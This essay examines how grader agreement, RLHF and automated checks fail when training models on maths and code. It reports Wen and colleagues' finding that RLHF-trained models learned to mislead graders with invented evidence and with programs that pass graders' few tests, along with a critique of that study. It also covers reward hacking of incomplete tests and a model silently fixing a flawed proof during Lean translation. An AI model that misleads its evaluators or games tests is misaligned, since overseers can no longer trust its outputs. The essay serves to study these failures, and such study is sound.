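Published experiments on small models suggest that human verdicts alone can raise accuracy in maths by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, but a checker does the same more reliably without them. In code, preferences that came partly from people added 3 or 4 points, while tests added 7 to 12. There is therefore little evidence that human graders add much accuracy beyond what a checker could, though they may help a policy learn faster.

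That estimate covers only people's judgements of a model's answers, but people also contribute in other ways. In Uesato and colleagues' study, training a model to imitate solutions written by people reduced its wrong answers from 54.3% to 41.1%, and no form of feedback improved it as much afterwards.

Accuracy scores can also improve for reasons other than training. One model got 41.1% of problems wrong on a single attempt but only 14.8% wrong when a reward model chose among 96 attempts, even though its training was the same. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know how many attempts each one used.

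Nobody outside the companies can make even a rough estimate of how much human feedback has improved the accuracy of the models most people use. A commercial model's published maths score reflects every kind of feedback it was given, from preference pairs to answer keys. To separate their effects, a developer would have to publish the model's accuracy after each stage, or train a second copy without the graders' verdicts. OpenAI published GPT-4's accuracy after each stage on multiple-choice exams, but didn't disclose what the graders had judged.

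## What happens when graders agree on a wrong answer?

When graders agree on a wrong answer, training reinforces it. Agreement is good evidence of correctness only if graders make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three graders are each right about calculus questions 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will then be wrong on the same question about once in a thousand. Now suppose 5% of the questions contain a trap that fools all three, perhaps a wrong solution that looks more rigorous than the right one, and that the graders do as well as before on the rest.

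| Number of graders | Majority is right, no traps | Majority is right, 5% traps | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong, 5% traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 12.0% |

Adding graders cancels out independent slips but not the traps, so the majority can be right at most 95% of the time. Unanimous verdicts become less trustworthy as the group grows, because a larger share of them come from traps. With nine graders, at least one usually slips on an ordinary question, while all nine still agree on the wrong answer to a trap.

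### How graders come to share mistakes

One reason graders agree on a wrong answer is that a fluent, well-laid-out solution will probably seem right to most readers, even when it is wrong. Lack of time has a similar effect, because hurried graders tend to check the same easy things and skip the same hard ones.

Graders can also share a gap in their knowledge. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website listed a problem as "open" if its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. The other researchers' agreement added no evidence for the claim, since they seem to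 have misread the list in the same way.

Finally, graders who consult the same AI tool will tend to repeat its mistakes, so their agreement mostly measures how consistent the tool is.

### Training a model to convince people

Shared mistakes become more dangerous once a policy trains on them, because the policy can learn to produce answers that fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

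In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct option. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

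The researchers trained two policies for the reading task. One used a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

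They then had people judge answers to 250 questions from each task, with each question answered once by the model before RLHF and once by the model after it. The 35 graders of the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes per answer. The ten graders of the programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Graders were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

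| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in graders' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that graders approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but true correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how flawed rewards can make a policy change abruptly, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the policy trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the rise in wrongly approved ones.

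After task-specific training, graders of the reading task did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. When most graders would approve a wrong answer, taking a majority vote makes the result worse. If every wrong answer is equally convincing and graders judge independently, a majority of three would have approved 37% of the wrong answers before training, compared with 41% for one grader. After training, a majority would have approved 72%, compared with 65% for one grader.

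Training had changed the policies' wrong answers in ways that made the graders' usual checks less likely to catch them. In the reading task, the model invented supporting evidence both before and after training, but after training, graders found the inventions more believable and the arguments contradicted themselves less. In programming, the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a grader tried, while the trained model's could pass every test the grader thought of. One passed all four of a grader's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The programs had also become harder to read, so graders relied even more on their own few tests.

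Wen and colleagues also found that different graders' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If the graders shared only some ability to recognise working programs, their verdicts would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of their agreement therefore seems to have come from something else, probably the similar simple tests they wrote.

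### Did RLHF cause it?

The study has clear limitations. Both models were small and are now very old. The programming reward came from two tests, a rough stand-in for human feedback, and only ten people judged the programs. Graders also had only three minutes for the reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, so finishing it in that time would have meant reading more than 1,200 words a minute. Graders who have to skim are easy to mislead, although Wen and colleagues call the time limits decent and earlier research had used similar ones.

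Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection, about the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs, which they say made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. One of the original researchers seems to have defended the setup as realistic, judging by *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum discussion of the critique.

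The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. The critique does less to weaken the evidence about graders, because bugs in the training code can't explain how they judged the original model's answers. Before any RLHF, graders given a few minutes already approved 30% to 47% of the wrong answers in the table.

Chandna and colleagues also accept the general idea that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in practice. In another experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In one of the paper's tests, RLHF also made the model more likely to use empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are technically true but misleading.

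### Contractors who let a chatbot choose

All of this assumes that graders are trying. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that some of OpenAI's contractors were using AI to do their work, which the rules prohibited. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, some projects had more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said that people used AI all the time and often lost their jobs for it. Another admitted to using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter.

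A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, described choosing answers at random without paying attention, or deliberately choosing the worst one. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, told him it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

The account comes from a few anonymous workers, so we can't tell from it how common the behaviour is, or whether it affects code and maths more than other work. But Wen and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale. They hired 20 people to judge programs and kept ten after a trial period, dropping those they found careless or cheating, for example by submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. They also disabled copying in the grading software so that graders couldn't paste the code into a chatbot.

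These kinds of misconduct weaken a reward model's preference for the correct answer by different amounts. Suppose 95% of honest graders prefer the correct answer to a question. If one grader in ten chooses at random, the share preferring it falls to 90.5%, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry formula drops from 2.94 to 2.25. If one in ten deliberately picks the worse answer, and can recognise it as well as an honest grader can, the share falls to 86% and the lead to 1.82. The reward still favours the correct answer in both cases.

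Now suppose three in five graders ask the same chatbot, and it picks the wrong answer. Only 38% of graders choose the correct one, so the wrong answer scores higher. Stronger optimisation would reinforce it further, as in the earlier example where most graders were wrong.

Random choices can also be detected because they reduce agreement between graders, whereas copied verdicts increase it. A developer who kept graders based on their agreement might therefore dismiss the careful ones. According to the documents Cox obtained, reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and work finished suspiciously fast.

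### Passing the test without doing the task

A program that checks answers can fail in the same way as a group of graders, because a test that covers too little accepts the same incomplete work every time. A policy that earns a high reward this way is reward hacking, because it passes the tests without doing what the user asked.

Wen and colleagues' programming policy is an example, since its reward came from two tests instead of people. Approval rose by 14 points with almost no gain in correctness. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. Correctness then improved, and the policy's wrong programs misled people much less often. The algorithm was the same, so the incomplete reward probably explains most of the difference. But Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the setup applies here too.

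How often reward hacking happens depends on how much of the task the tests cover and how hard the task is to do properly. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro showed that opportunities for it are common even in carefully built test sets. A policy won't exploit every gap in the tests, but repeated training gives it many chances to find one.

Developers may also find reward hacking hard to notice. They usually check for it by reading a sample of answers, but Wen and colleagues point out that an answer that fools graders can fool developers too. A faulty test is easier to correct than a shared misconception. Once someone finds the gap, the developer can add the missing case and rerun the test on every stored answer with little effort. Correcting graders' verdicts would mean asking people to judge the answers again.

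### When hardly anyone can check the proof

Research mathematics is the hardest case, because a new proof may have only a few qualified readers. These readers have often read the same papers and learned the same methods, so their errors are less likely to be independent than those of a large group of olympiad graders.

In February 2026, OpenAI shared its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level maths problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, based on expert feedback, at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed that its attempt at the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. The mathematicians who set the problems had already solved them, so there was a known solution to compare the attempt with.

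On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Most of the problems they addressed had no known solution. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal, computer-checked proof might contain errors. About 42% of the main results had such a proof, written in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

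OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A reader who took the first paper's result as given could have checked either of the others line by line without finding the mistake.

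Accounts differ on who caught it. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the errors in an internal audit. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

Expert review since then has been slow and partial. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

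Poor writing makes review harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. But an expert who can't follow a proof hasn't shown that it is wrong, and a grader in the same position could only guess whether it was right.

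Some results aren't available to outside reviewers. On October 26, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another famous problem, concerning the Yang–Mills theory that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it, because it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Five people can catch many mistakes, but they may share assumptions that a larger group would question.

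### More time and better help

The simplest remedy is to give graders more time, which would probably prevent many of the mistakes that come from skimming. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, just reading a passage from Wen and colleagues' reading task would take roughly 15 minutes, five times as long as the graders had.

Extra time helps graders much less when they lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote a few more tests, yet they made more grading mistakes. Time alone didn't keep errors out of FrontierMath's answer keys either, and some survived expert review.

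Critic models can supply knowledge that graders lack. OpenAI's CriticGPT found many bugs that people had missed, but it also reported some that didn't exist, so a grader must still be able to judge the critique. When the mathematician in *Information Age* asked ChatGPT about the new results, it called at least one of the most prominent a serious hallucination. That doesn't help a reader who can't follow the proof, since the criticism may itself be wrong.

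A critique helps more when it directs people to something they can check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one of OpenAI's written proofs with its Lean version. After about three minutes, it pointed to a mismatch and gave the page and line numbers, so the researchers could compare the passages themselves. But graders who share a critic will still tend to miss whatever the critic misses.

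Graders who mark each step are less likely to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds confident. Wen and colleagues collected only right-or-wrong judgments, and they suggest testing whether giving more detailed feedback makes graders harder to mislead.

Step marking still depends on graders knowing enough to judge each step. They can all accept the same false step if it relies on a theorem none of them knows well. They can also miss a case the argument never mentions, because there is no line to mark. Judging steps one at a time wouldn't have exposed the sign error in the two dependent manuscripts if graders had accepted the earlier result.

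### What a Lean check covers

Lean checks the logic without human judgement, which makes it the strongest of the four remedies. It would presumably have caught the sign error.

A valid Lean proof does not, however, show that the accompanying explanation is right. Bastounis and colleagues give the example that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², and neither factor is negative in that range. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write that argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean therefore confirmed the claim without checking the user's argument.

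Suppose a policy writes an ordinary proof, a second model translates it into Lean, and the policy earns a reward if Lean accepts the result. Lean checks every step of the translation, but the translator may fix mistakes without flagging them. The policy can then earn the full reward for a faulty argument, just as it can under outcome supervision for a right final answer with bad working. A developer can avoid this by having the policy write the Lean proof directly, but then the reward doesn't apply to the explanation that people will read.

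Something similar happened with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the equations can break down in finite time, and published a Lean version alongside it. In one lemma, the paper claims an estimate that requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result is weaker because it requires five. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method.

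Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean version establishes the main result, according to *Hindustan Times*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But mathematicians trying to learn the method from the paper can't rely on the Lean check to confirm each step in the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so automatic translation can't guarantee a faithful version in general.

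The formal proof also needs some inspection. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's explanation of such releases, notes that a file can add its own assumptions or contain a placeholder for a missing proof. Both are easier to detect than the mistranslated statements described earlier, which produce no error message.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. When OpenAI published ten results from Astra in August 2026, Scientific American reported that mathematicians had found two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Most questions outside pure mathematics are even harder to check with Lean. It can verify that a program matches a formal specification, but the specification may leave out something the user wanted. A chemist's explanation of why a reaction fails depends on experimental evidence, which no proof assistant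 can supply.
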